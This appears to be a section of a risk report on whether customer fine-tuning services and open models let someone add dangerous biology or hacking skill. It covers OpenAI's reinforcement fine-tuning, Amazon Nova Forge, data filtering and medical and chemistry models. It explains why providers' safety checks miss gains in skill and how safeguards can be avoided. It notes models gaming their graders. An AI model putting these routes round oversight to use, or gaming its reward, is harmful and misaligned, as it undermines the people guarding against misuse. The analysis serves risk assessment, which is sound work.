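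Partial credit can get around this limit. Suppose that seven of eight attempts score 0 and the eighth scores 0.2 for getting partway. Its advantage is +2.65, the same as for a complete success, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the score. The model can therefore learn to get partway before it has ever completed the task, and may later start completing it in some attempts. OpenAI recommended graders that give a gradual score rather than a pass or fail, and Microsoft (2026) warns that models learn little from rewards that are too rare or too uniform.

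Jayadas and colleagues tested this by training a very small model (0.8 billion weights) to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. One grader gave credit only for an exact answer, while two others gave partial credit for overlapping words. In all three repetitions, the exact-answer grader produced the worst model at the same training length, even when the models were scored on exact answers. Partial credit may matter less for a model that already succeeds fairly often. In *Recreating OpenAI’s reinforcement fine-tuning demo with Llama models* (2025), a Llama model learned to rank genes by how likely they were to cause a disease. It put the right gene first about as often with a pass-or-fail grader as with one that gave partial credit.

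In a safety case, a developer can't treat a score of 0% on a complete task as proof that reinforcement fine-tuning would fail, because a customer may be able to give the model partial credit for progress towards it. However, the model may find ways to collect partial credit without doing the task. In an early version of the Llama experiment, a smaller model learned to name a single gene instead of ranking them all, because this avoided a penalty for unnecessary text.

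### Whether the training adds new skill

In the 2024 video, OpenAI said its customers' models would learn to "reason in entirely new ways over custom domains". Its guide more modestly describes a model that samples many answers and gradually shifts towards the best ones. Researchers similarly disagree about whether this training teaches a model new ways to reason or makes it more likely to give the best answers it could already produce.

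The argument that training only makes a model more reliable is that each update strengthens something the model has just done, so the model must already have been able to do it. Training can even make the model lose some skill, because making one approach more likely makes others less likely, including rare ones that may be the only way to solve the hardest problems. This would explain why Yue and colleagues found that the original models overtook the trained ones when both had many tries.

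Reinforcement fine-tuning might give a model new skill because the model uses the same weights for every task. Practice on problems that it sometimes solves can therefore raise its chances on problems that it almost never solves. Once it begins to solve those, they become useful for training too, and over many rounds the model may become much more skilled than it was at the start.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ProRL*, a study from the chip company Nvidia. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a mix of mathematics, code, science and logic problems. The trained model beat the original on many tasks even when both had many tries, and it solved some that the original failed every time. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. On some mathematics benchmarks, where the original was already strong, success over many tries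 stayed flat or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

Later work has not settled the dispute. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports a rise in pass@256, which supports Nvidia's side, but *What Broke & Why* reports a fall in pass@64, which supports the other side.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to call a very large gain in reliability a new capability. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 0.01% to 1% per try. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) would rise from about 3% to about 92%. In such a test, the original model would almost certainly look incapable and the trained model would look capable, even though the original could have solved the problem with enough tries. But if an attacker could not afford or check the thousands of tries that the original needs,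 the training has given them an ability they did not have.

Jayadas and colleagues trained for about 312 steps, at $120 to $140 per run, while Liu and colleagues trained for more than six times as many. Many customers' jobs are probably closer to the shorter run, or even shorter, and will mostly make the model more reliable at what it can already do. A determined customer with a large set of well-chosen problems could train for longer.

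Neither side's experiments cover o4-mini or GPT-5. OpenAI had already trained both models heavily with reinforcement learning before customers could fine-tune them, which could leave less untapped skill for a customer's training to bring out, as seemed to happen with gpt-oss.

### What customers have gained

The rare-disease demonstration is the best documented of OpenAI's examples. A computational biologist at Berkeley Lab and his collaborators had extracted patients' symptoms and the responsible genes from hundreds of published case reports. OpenAI trained o1-mini on about 1,100 of these cases. Given a patient's symptoms, the model ranked the genes that might be responsible, and the grader gave a higher score the closer the correct gene was to the top.

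OpenAI then tested the models on about 200 cases. The original o1-mini ranked the right gene first in 17% of them, the larger o1 in 25%, and the trained o1-mini in 31%. None of the correct genes had been a correct answer in training, so the trained model could not have succeeded just by memorising them. The Decoder reports that the right gene appeared somewhere in the trained model's list up to 45% of the time.

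With 200 cases, each of these percentages has a standard error of about three points, so the trained model's 14-point gain over the original model is very unlikely to be luck, but its six-point lead over o1 could be. The result shows that about a thousand examples can substantially improve a small model's score on a biological task that takes specialist knowledge. It doesn't show how much of the gain was new skill, because OpenAI did not report how the original model did with many tries or a better prompt.

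The Llama experiment suggests that the prompt could matter a great deal. It used about 600 examples of a similar genetics task to train a model with 8 billion weights, at a cost of about $50. On roughly 270 test cases, the model ranked the right gene first 24% of the time before training and 50% after. A Llama model about nine times the size scored 48% without this training. But before training, the smaller model had often reasoned for so long that it ran out of space to answer. Telling it to keep its reasoning under 200 words raised its score to 38% without any training, which is more than half of the gain.

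Jayadas and colleagues saw something similar. Reinforcement learning raised their model's average score on seven sets of questions from 9.2% to 35.2%, a 3.8-fold gain. Before training, however, a simpler prompt had already raised the score 6.6-fold, and choosing the best of 12 versions had raised it roughly another 1.7-fold. A developer that tests a model with one poorly chosen prompt could badly underestimate what a customer will get from it, and could then mistake the difference for an effect of fine-tuning.

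The gains may also be narrow. The Llama experiment used two sets of genetics data, and a model trained on only one did poorly on the other, so the author had to mix the two before training. A customer may therefore need practice tasks that closely resemble the real one, and these could be hard to find for a dangerous skill.

OpenAI also publicised results from several companies when it launched o4-mini training, which VentureBeat listed:

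- Accordance AI improved accuracy on tax analysis by 39%.
- Ambience Healthcare's model beat physicians by 12 points at assigning medical billing codes.
- Harvey, which makes legal software, improved a combined measure of accuracy and completeness in extracting citations by 20%.
- Runloop improved the generation of code for the payment company Stripe by 12%.
- Milo improved the handling of complex scheduling problems by 25 points.
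- SafetyKit raised its content moderation score from 86% to 90%.

These figures are hard to compare because some are relative gains, others are percentage points, and Ambience's is measured against physicians rather than the untrained model. VentureBeat's report has no sample sizes. OpenAI chose these customers to promote the service, so the list probably leaves out customers for whom it did not work.

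*Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, by Jesson, gives a less selective picture. Jesson works at TensorZero, which makes software for managing and improving AI models, and he tried OpenAI's service on three tasks. The trained o4-mini got better at extracting names from text and at working in a computer terminal, but worse at customer service.

The terminal result is the most relevant to hacking, since a hacking agent does much of its work by typing commands. Jesson reports a significant improvement from two recorded sessions, which contained 17 model responses in total. The job cost about $169. Supervised fine-tuning made GPT-4.1 mini worse at the same task, though this compares different models as well as different methods. With so little training data, the model is more likely to have improved by learning better habits than by gaining new knowledge. Other teams have used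 reinforcement learning to train chemistry models and security agents.

### Limits on a customer

Cost is a weak limit on how much a customer can train a model. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the service automatically pauses a job once training and grading have cost $5,000, but the customer can then resume it with no further limit on cost. The pause protects customers from unexpected bills and won't stop someone who is willing to pay. Even $5,000 would cover about 30 jobs like Jesson's terminal experiment.

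The limit on training data is also high. In its guide, OpenAI allows up to 50,000 training examples, almost 190 times as many as the 264 hacking challenges it used to train gpt-oss, and suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred. A customer is much more likely to run short of good tasks than to reach the limit.

The grader is a more serious constraint. OpenAI requires it to score answers without a person's help. On Microsoft's service, a customer can use another language model as the grader, compare the answer with a known one, or write a short program to check it. The program runs on one processor core for at most two minutes, with two gigabytes of memory and no network access. It can check a calculation or compare a gene with the right answer, but it can't use outside systems or wait for a laboratory result.

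These restrictions make it harder to train a hacking agent, because the natural way to grade an attack is to run it against a practice system. But they do not apply to every service. Microsoft is privately testing endpoint graders, which send the model's answer to a remote server for scoring. It has also offered GPT-5 training in which the model uses the customer's tools as it reasons. On Bedrock, the customer's grader runs on Lambda, Amazon's service for running code on demand. Tinker customers can calculate scores on their own machines by any method.

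Vetting may be the strongest limit on who can train a closed model. OpenAI accepted only verified organisations and has since stopped taking new customers. Customers who want to train GPT-5 must ask their Microsoft account team about enrolling. Vetting should keep out most anonymous attackers, but it does not stop a legitimate customer from accidentally increasing a model's dangerous skills, or an employee from misusing a company's model.

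### What the safety checks measure

The providers also check what customers train. OpenAI screens the data before training begins and tests the resulting model before the customer can use it. It screens the snapshot from a paused job in the same way.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists the 13 categories in which the company tests the finished model. They fall under hate, threatening harassment, violence, sexual content, self-harm, propaganda, sensitive data, help with illicit acts and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. Each category has a pass mark, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many of its answers fail. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models.

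All 13 categories concern harmful answers, and none measures how good the model has become at biology or hacking. The closest is the category for illicit acts, which could detect whether fine-tuning has removed a model's refusals and it now gives instructions for crimes. A model could become much better at fixing failed virology experiments and still pass if it kept refusing openly harmful requests. Much of the knowledge involved is the same for legitimate and illegitimate work, so a test for harmful answers is unlikely to detect the improvement.

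Microsoft's checks have the same gap. Microsoft rejects training data that contains too much harmful content, such as hate, violence or self-harm. It then uses its standard safety metrics to test the trained model for potentially harmful responses.

OpenAI separately classifies requests to GPT-5 and later models by biological and chemical risk, and can block users or whole organisations that repeatedly make suspicious ones. This could stop someone from using a model's dangerous skill, whether or not fine-tuning had increased it. But the system does not measure skill, and OpenAI describes it only for GPT-5 and later, so it may not have covered customers of the o4-mini service.

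A provider could measure skill directly by giving the model the same biology and hacking tests before and after a customer trains it. The tests can be short. ProtocolQA has 108 questions and TroubleshootingBench has 156, and OpenAI already lets customers test a model on up to 1,000 examples during a training job. But tests this small would catch only large changes. For a model that scores about 25% on TroubleshootingBench, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a provider could easily miss a gain of five points. Detecting a gain that small would take more questions or several attempts at each.

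## Amazon Nova Forge and adding new knowledge by further training

Reinforcement fine-tuning works best when a model already succeeds at a task some of the time. If the model fails because it lacks knowledge, a customer has to supply that knowledge, and continued pre-training is the usual way to build it into the weights. Anyone can do this to an open-weight model. In December 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, began selling continued pre-training for Amazon's closed Nova models through its Nova Forge service.

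### Starting from an unfinished model

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, as they train it. Most fine-tuning services offer only the finished model, but AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* describes three checkpoints that customers can start from, taken after pre-training, mid-training and post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-training* (2025) places mid-training between general pre-training and the specialised post-training that produces an assistant, though developers disagree about exactly what it covers.

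AWS argues that ordinary fine-tuning comes too late, because a fully trained model is hard to steer towards a new field. In its June 2026 guide, *The art and science of hyperparameter optimization on Amazon Nova Forge*, AWS therefore says that the choice of checkpoint matters more for continued pre-training than any other setting. The guide measures text in tokens, the pieces a model reads, which average about three-quarters of an English word.

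| Checkpoint | Suitable data | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | More than 100 billion tokens | A model that learns new material fastest but can't yet follow instructions |
| Mid-trained | Medium-sized collections | A compromise, with some ability to follow instructions |
| Post-trained | Smaller collections, or LoRA | A finished assistant that resists change the most |

One hundred billion tokens is about 75 billion words, hundreds of times more than most customers could gather from a company archive or a field's literature. Customers with less text can still start from the earliest checkpoint, but AWS steers them towards later ones, which absorb less new knowledge.

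AWS says the earliest checkpoint has had no instruction training, so customers must add that themselves. It presumably hasn't learned to refuse dangerous requests either, in which case a customer would have no refusals to remove.

Training on a narrow subject can make a model forget other things, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. AWS's *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (2026) describes training Nova 2 Lite to classify customer feedback. Training on the customer's data alone raised the model's score on this task by 17 points but lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 75% to 47%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost more than half of its lead over chance.

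Nova Forge lets customers reduce this damage by mixing in training data that Amazon has selected. A model trained on one part of Amazon's data to three parts of the customer's kept an MMLU score of 74% and still gained 12 points on the feedback task. This matters for a biology assistant, because planning an experiment takes general reasoning as well as specialist facts. Someone who retrains an open-weight model has to find suitable data for the mix themselves.

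The customer can then use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model a task, and reinforcement fine-tuning to improve it. Customers run the grader, which scores the model's attempts, on their own systems. AWS gives the example of chemistry tools that score molecular designs. The grader can also score a long series of actions, such as those an agent takes. AWS doesn't expect reinforcement fine-tuning to add knowledge, and says it can't close large gaps in knowledge or reasoning. It advises customers to start reinforcement fine-tuning only if the model already earns a positive score on more than about 5% of attempts.

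### What early customers report

AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs* quotes several customers. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, trained Nova 2 Lite on its private code. The trained model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percentage points at writing new code and by 20 on a test of function calls. Nimbus Therapeutics, a drug company, says its version beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 20–50% at predicting the properties of molecules.

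These comparisons don't show how much the training added, because they omit Nova 2 Lite's scores before training and AWS chose the testimonials. Nimbus describes only supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning, so its result provides little evidence about continued pre-training.

AWS's guide gives one before-and-after result close to biology. Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA raised a Nova 2 model's score on MedReason, a set of medical reasoning questions, from 57.4% to about 63.5%. The run used about 10,000 examples, in 312 batches of 32. The six-point gain is useful, but the model may have learned how to approach the questions rather than any new medicine.

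### Cost, hosting and safeguards

AWS told CNBC that Nova Forge costs $100,000 a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025). Newsio reports that help from Amazon's engineers costs extra. The fee would deter a hobbyist, but it is small next to the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed an attacker would have.

Customers train on AWS's machines and then run the model privately on Bedrock. The consultancy Info-Tech Research Group points out that AWS's documentation describes no way to export the weights. Amazon can therefore still cut off a customer who misuses a Nova model. It has no such control over Ergo, an open-weight model for software and agent work that Amazon (2026) released on December 1.

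Customers get access to Nova Forge by requesting a subscription through AWS's console. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* lists account permissions and technical set-up as the prerequisites and mentions no review of the customer's data or purpose. It also describes a toolkit for training a model to follow Amazon's responsible AI guidelines and for filtering the model's answers.

Approved businesses can loosen some of Nova's content restrictions. AWS's *Teaching models to forget* explains that the adjustable "safety" settings cover dangerous activities, weapons and controlled substances, and AWS's *customizable content moderation* adds a "security" group that covers malware. Customers can't change the controls that protect children and privacy. AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup* lists these settings as available for the first-generation Lite and Pro models, and customers have to ask an account manager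 whether their business qualifies.

AWS may also run automated classifiers on a Forge model's inputs and outputs. According to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, no AWS employee reads them, but AWS can ask a customer to explain suspicious use and can suspend access. Like OpenAI's and Microsoft's checks, the classifiers screen for harmful content and don't measure the model's skill.

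### Whether Amazon's safety evaluations cover these models

Amazon's safety framework sets one critical threshold each for weapons, hacking and automated AI research. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Amazon promises to test each frontier model's maximum skill before release, and again before any major update that could meaningfully increase it. The framework leaves open whether a customer's training counts as an update. Its one safeguard for fine-tuning is to make models resistant to customers' attempts to undo the safety training that makes them refuse harmful requests.

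Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) tested Nova 2 Lite, the model in most of the Forge examples, and concluded in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* that it stayed below all three thresholds. They published in January, a month after Nova Forge opened, but don't mention the service or customers' models. They call the results "indicative" of one customised model, the version of Nova 2 Lite that powers Amazon's own Nova Act agent.

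The closest thing to a statement about fine-tuning is in an earlier report, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025). METR reviewed part of that work, judging only whether Nova Premier could automate AI research, and thought that better prompts or "modest fine-tuning" would be unlikely to change the result. Its opinion therefore doesn't extend to biology or hacking.

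AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), a guide to the model's intended use and limits, makes customers responsible for testing any version they customise. None of these documents shows that anyone tests Forge customers' models for biological or hacking skill.

Amazon also appears to have run some of its tests with safeguards on. In one hacking challenge, content filters stopped Nova Premier before it could write the final exploit. METR noticed active filters during the AI research tests too, and recommended repeating some of those tests without safeguards. A low score under those conditions may partly reflect refusals that a Forge customer could avoid by starting from an early checkpoint.

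An outside company's study with nearly 800 participants found that Nova 2 Lite meaningfully helped them plan radiological attacks. Amazon responded by improving its filters and monitoring. Those measures don't remove the skill from the weights, and Amazon doesn't say whether they apply to Forge models.

Judging by its test scores, Nova 2 Lite already has much of the published factual knowledge but is weaker in practical skills, which a customer might try to add. It answered about 82% of questions correctly on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. It did much worse at finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols, scoring 49% on ProtocolQA and 24% on BioLP-bench, a similar test with open-ended answers. In hacking, it solved 10% of 40 capture-the-flag challenges alone and 15% with guidance. Training on ordinary text may not teach practical skills as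 well as it teaches facts.

### Why a few mentions of a fact rarely teach it

Training a model on a sentence changes its weights so that each word becomes a little more likely to follow the words before it. This can teach the model to continue that sentence without teaching it to use the fact in another setting. Later training on other text also partly reverses the change.

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented people, each followed by the person's name. The model then produced the right name from a description about 97% of the time, but almost never produced the right description from a name.

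Varied wording matters as much as repetition. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then taught the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, the models answered about 10% of the test questions correctly, even though they could recite the biographies. With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with the facts in a different order, they answered about 97% correctly.

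Commercial fine-tuning services had the same difficulty. For *FineTuneBench* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou trained five OpenAI and Google models through the companies' own services. They tested new knowledge with questions about recent news and fictional people, and tested updated knowledge with questions about revised medical guidelines and code changes. OpenAI's models largely memorised the training questions. On reworded or related questions, the five models averaged 37% accuracy for new knowledge and 19% for updates. Google's two models learned almost nothing, and GPT-4o mini did better than the larger GPT-4o.

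These models are two years old and the training sets were small, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to current services. The gap between memorising an answer and being able to use it is more likely to persist. A customer who uploads a few hundred specialist questions will probably get a model that has learned those answers and not much more.

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it less reliable. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues sorted factual questions by whether Google's PaLM 2 could already answer them, then fine-tuned the model on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions it had previously got right, roughly in proportion to the number of new facts it had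 learned.

The best results came from stopping training early, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers is mostly elicitation, meaning it teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. For someone following a dangerous protocol, a few extra facts might not be worth a higher rate of errors elsewhere.

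### How a customer could add more

A customer can get around much of this by training on far more text about the same facts. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), Yang, Band and colleagues at Stanford started with 265 articles and books containing about 1.3 million tokens. Training Llama 3 8B on the originals slightly lowered its score on questions about them. The team had a stronger model write about 455 million tokens of new passages on how the people and things in each text were related. Training on these instead raised the score from 39.5% to 56.2%.

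The rewritten collection was about 350 times the size of the original, but a customer with a modest budget could still afford it. Continued pre-training can therefore teach a model new knowledge from a small archive. The study used multiple-choice questions about the contents of books, so it doesn't show that the same method teaches practical skill.

Continued pre-training can also improve a strong model more broadly. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024) started with a finished model of 15 billion weights, trained on 8 trillion tokens. Further training on a carefully chosen mix of text improved its average accuracy by 9% compared with continuing on the original data.

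The choice between LoRA and full training matters more as the amount of new material grows. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two by training Llama 2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, LoRA reached 22.4% after 20 billion tokens. Full training reached 21.8% after only 4 billion and 26.3% after 20 billion. However, LoRA preserved more of the model's other abilities.

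*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, is more favourable to LoRA. They found that LoRA matched full training on small and medium-sized supervised datasets when they applied it to every layer of the model, but fell behind when the dataset held more information than the added weights could store. In reinforcement learning, it matched full training even at its smallest size.

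Schulman and colleagues explain this by counting bits of information. A grader that marks each attempt right or wrong gives at most one bit per attempt. Their example used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, so the model could learn at most about 320,000 bits from the scores. The smallest LoRA they used had about 3 million weights, which is more than enough to store that. Ordinary text carries very roughly one bit per token, so a customer's 100 million tokens would hold about 300 times as much information as those scores.

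Reinforcement fine-tuning and continued pre-training are best treated as separate risks, because training on right-or-wrong scores can reinforce the approaches that work but can't teach a model the contents of a laboratory's archive. The two studies of LoRA are also fairly consistent, because Biderman and colleagues saw the largest gap between LoRA and full training with billions of tokens. A service that offers only LoRA, such as Tinker, may therefore limit how much knowledge a very large text collection can add, but it would do little to limit training on a few thousand examples. Nova Forge offers both LoRA and full training.

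### Retraining models that never saw the hazardous text

The most direct test in biology is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models scored close to chance on questions about these topics, with no noticeable loss of general ability. The team then tried to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats.

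The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. They improved, but not to the level of a model trained on the material during pre-training. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training failed after less than a tenth as much further training. The further training used about 0.05% as much text as the original training, which partly explains why it could not fully make up for the missing material.

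For a customer, 300 million tokens, or about 225 million words, is a lot of specialist text. Computing time is a much smaller obstacle, since one rough estimate puts the cost of the retraining at about $200. An attacker could afford to repeat it many times or train for longer. The experiment shows that the knowledge was slow to return at that scale, but it doesn't show that the barrier would last.

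The filtered models could still use hazardous information that the researchers put in the prompt. This undid much of the benefit of filtering, because someone who has the documents can give them to the model without any training. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

Several of the same researchers reviewed the evidence on filtering in a 2026 follow-up, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues). They conclude that filtering creates more durable gaps when developers remove a whole scientific field than when they remove a niche topic. They note that it appeared ineffective for gpt-oss, where OpenAI saw no clear effect from halving the ordinary biology text. They leave open whether filtering could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

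It is also unclear how well the result holds for larger models. Larger models tend to learn more from each example and to know more about related subjects, so they might recover missing knowledge from less text. Casper and colleagues ask whether such models will need more extensive filtering. There seem to be no published measurements of whether resistance to retraining falls with model size.

Unlike the filtered models, most commercial models already have much of the published knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues removed. Nova 2 Lite, for example, scores 82% on WMDP-Bio. A customer who trained such a model on more published biology would often be repeating material it has already learned. Unpublished laboratory records are more likely to contain something new, but *Deep Ignorance* did not test training on them.

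### Comparing training with handing over the documents

Instead of training a model on documents, customers can often paste a few into the prompt or use retrieval, in which a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to each question. Nova 2 Lite accepts up to a million tokens at once, enough for a long book or a large body of code. AWS recommends that customers consider retrieval when they need answers based on specialist or private knowledge.

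Any estimate of the danger from adding knowledge should therefore start with a model that already has the documents:

added uplift = score of the trained model with the documents − score of the original model with the documents

Two studies measured both quantities. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues at Microsoft tested Mistral 7B on multiple-choice questions about news more recent than its training data. They trained the model on the source text and several paraphrases of each passage. The Stanford team made the same kind of comparison in *Synthetic continued pretraining*.

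| Model and test | Original | After training | With retrieval only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, recent news | 48.1% | 58.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, articles and books | 39.5% | 56.2% | 60.4% | 62.6% |

Without retrieval, training raised scores by 10.7 points in the first study and 16.7 in the second. When the model already had retrieval, training lowered scores by 4.5 points in the first study and raised them by 2.2 in the second. A developer who counted the full gain measured without retrieval would greatly overstate what training adds for a customer who already has the documents.

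Both studies used small models and tested them on questions whose answers appeared in particular passages, which suits retrieval. Training may add more when the answer depends on a pattern across thousands of records, such as how a molecule's structure affects its properties. It may also help when users don't know enough to search for the right document, or when an agent needs the knowledge at every step of a long task. AWS similarly argues for Nova Forge on the grounds that retrieval can't build specialised knowledge into a model's core understanding. AWS has a commercial interest in that claim, but it could be right about tasks like Nimbus's work on molecules.

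A developer can measure much of the risk from added knowledge without any training by giving a helpful-only model relevant documents during its biology and hacking tests. OpenAI gave gpt-oss web browsing, which supplies some of these documents, but only public ones. To approximate what a drug company could add from its own archive, testers would need unpublished protocols and experimental records, and questions that those records help to answer.

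## Models adapted for medicine, chemistry and biology

Several research groups and companies have tried to make a general model better at medicine, chemistry or biology, and have published their scores. They had similar resources to a motivated, well-funded customer, so their results show roughly what such a customer can achieve. Comparing each tuned model with its starting model shows how much the training added, while a comparison with the best general model of the time shows whether the tuned model offered anything people couldn't already get.

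### Medical models and the models they came from

In 2023 and 2024, researchers released many medical versions of open models such as Llama and Mistral. They typically continued pre-training the models on medical articles and reported good scores on medical exam questions. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the medical training produced those scores. It compared ten of the medical models, ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion weights, with the exact models they were adapted from.

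Earlier comparisons were often unfair. Some teams compared their model with one of a different size, and many used a single fixed prompt for every model, which might suit one model far better than another. Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt separately for each model. When the prompt included worked examples, they tried up to 110 combinations of format and examples and kept the best. They counted a win only if the difference was statistically significant.

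| Type of question | Worked examples in the prompt | Medical model better | No clear difference | Original model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | None | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes | None | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

The medical models lost more often than they won in every row. They probably lost some comparisons because they answered in the wrong format. When the team forced every model to pick an answer letter, the medical models lost only 14.6% of the knowledge comparisons, and about 70% showed no clear difference. The extra training seems to have changed most models' medical knowledge little and made some of them worse at following instructions.

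BioMistral-7B, however, beat its original on knowledge questions more often than it lost, although its scores were low. Two models with 70 billion weights also gained around 20 percentage points on some questions about full clinical notes. Both came from a version of Llama 2 that had not learned to follow instructions, and their training data included conversations, so their gains may have come more from learning to answer questions than from learning medicine.

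Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the tests' practice questions. The medical models then scored an average of 1.6 points higher on medical knowledge, but not significantly higher on clinical notes.

The most likely explanation is that the original models had already been trained on much of the same text, since most of the medical training data was public. The study is weaker evidence about customers who train on private records, and it did not test reinforcement learning. Teams have since reported larger gains, mostly using reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

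### ether0 and chemistry

FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, released a chemistry model called ether0 in June 2025. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues made it from Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion weights, without further pre-training on chemistry (*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, 2025).

They collected 640,730 problems, each with a molecule or a reaction as its answer. In some, the model had to predict the product of a reaction. In others, it had to propose a molecule with a given formula or make an existing one more soluble. Computer programs graded most of the answers. When no simple rule could check an answer, they used either a separate predictive model or a multiple-choice question with a known experimental result.

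Even DeepSeek R1, a general reasoning model much larger than Mistral, got fewer than 1% of the problems right on many of the tasks. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds, so Narayanan and colleagues first trained Mistral to imitate about 14,000 shortened examples of R1's reasoning, including some that ended in wrong answers. They then used reinforcement learning to train seven specialist versions, combined what these had learned in one model, and trained that model on all the tasks.

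The last stage took 384 H100 chips four days, or about 37,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $74,000 at $2 an hour. The specialists and any failed experiments would add to this, but a customer with a seven-figure budget could probably afford the project.

ether0 did better than the general models of the time, including o1 and Claude, on every type of problem that required it to write its own answer. It also beat four human contractors, who could use a drawing program but not search the internet. On multiple-choice questions it scored 50.1%, slightly below o1's 52.2%. Narayanan and colleagues think the written problems suited reinforcement learning better because there were more of them and many had several correct answers, which made memorising harder.

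The reaction-prediction result is the most useful for estimating how much data a customer needs. ether0 reached 70% accuracy after training on 46,000 examples. Molecular Transformer, a specialised chemistry model, scored 64.1% after training on nearly 480,000, and stayed below 30% when the team retrained it on ether0's smaller dataset. A model already trained on an enormous amount of text seems to need much less specialist data than one trained from scratch.

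It is hard to tell how much of ether0's improvement was newly learned skill, since a very low starting score doesn't prove that the skill was missing. Whether the skill was new may not matter much to a chemist who has to test each suggestion in a laboratory.

During training, ether0 also lost Mistral's ability to hold a conversation and follow general instructions, and the team did not train it to use tools. It learned to propose some molecules with undesirable features that the graders had not penalised, so the team filtered those answers out and rewarded better ones. The team does not expect it to do well outside the kinds of chemistry it practised. Someone planning a long project would still need a general model alongside it.

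### Biomni-R0 and a Stanford chemistry project

A Stanford team took a similar approach to biology research in *Biomni R0 32B Preview* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They started with Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 33 billion weights. They trained it to imitate good examples of Claude 4 Sonnet doing biomedical research tasks, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct, well-formatted answers. Its average score rose from 0.346 to 0.669, ahead of the frontier models in the comparison.

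Some of that gain probably came from imitating a stronger model, and a developer can't reproduce that part by running the original model more often. But imitation alone is unlikely to put a model of this size ahead of frontier models, so the reinforcement learning probably contributed much of the gain too.

Another Stanford group used Tinker to train a model to convert chemical names to formulas, raising its accuracy from 15% to 50%. This is a large gain on a very narrow task. A formula follows from a chemical name by fixed rules, and ordinary software can do the conversion. The result therefore shows that the model got better at following a procedure, but not that it could help someone with a new problem in chemistry.

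General training has produced even larger gains in basic chemistry. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on 796 questions about organic chemistry. GPT-4o answered 7% correctly. o3-mini, a general reasoning model, answered 28% to 59% correctly, depending on how long it reasoned. Reasoning models could also work out a molecule's name from its structure, which earlier models could not do.

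The successful projects all relied on tasks with answers that a program could check, as did the rare-disease demonstration, where each case had one known gene. Narayanan and colleagues argue that science suits this kind of training because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. This is true of predicting a reaction, but less so of a long laboratory project in which a mistake may not show up for weeks. A customer who wanted to train a model for such a project would have to build practice tasks that stand in for it.

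### OpenAI's life-science models

In 2026 OpenAI began making GPT-Rosalind, a series of life-science versions of its frontier models. OpenAI can train its models in ways that no customer can, so these versions suggest what a customer with good data might gain if a developer offered unusually full access.

OpenAI released the first version of GPT-Rosalind in April. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the model beat the general GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a set of research tasks such as searching the literature and designing protocols. On BixBench, which tests the analysis of biological data, it scored 75.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 73.2%, according to heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*.

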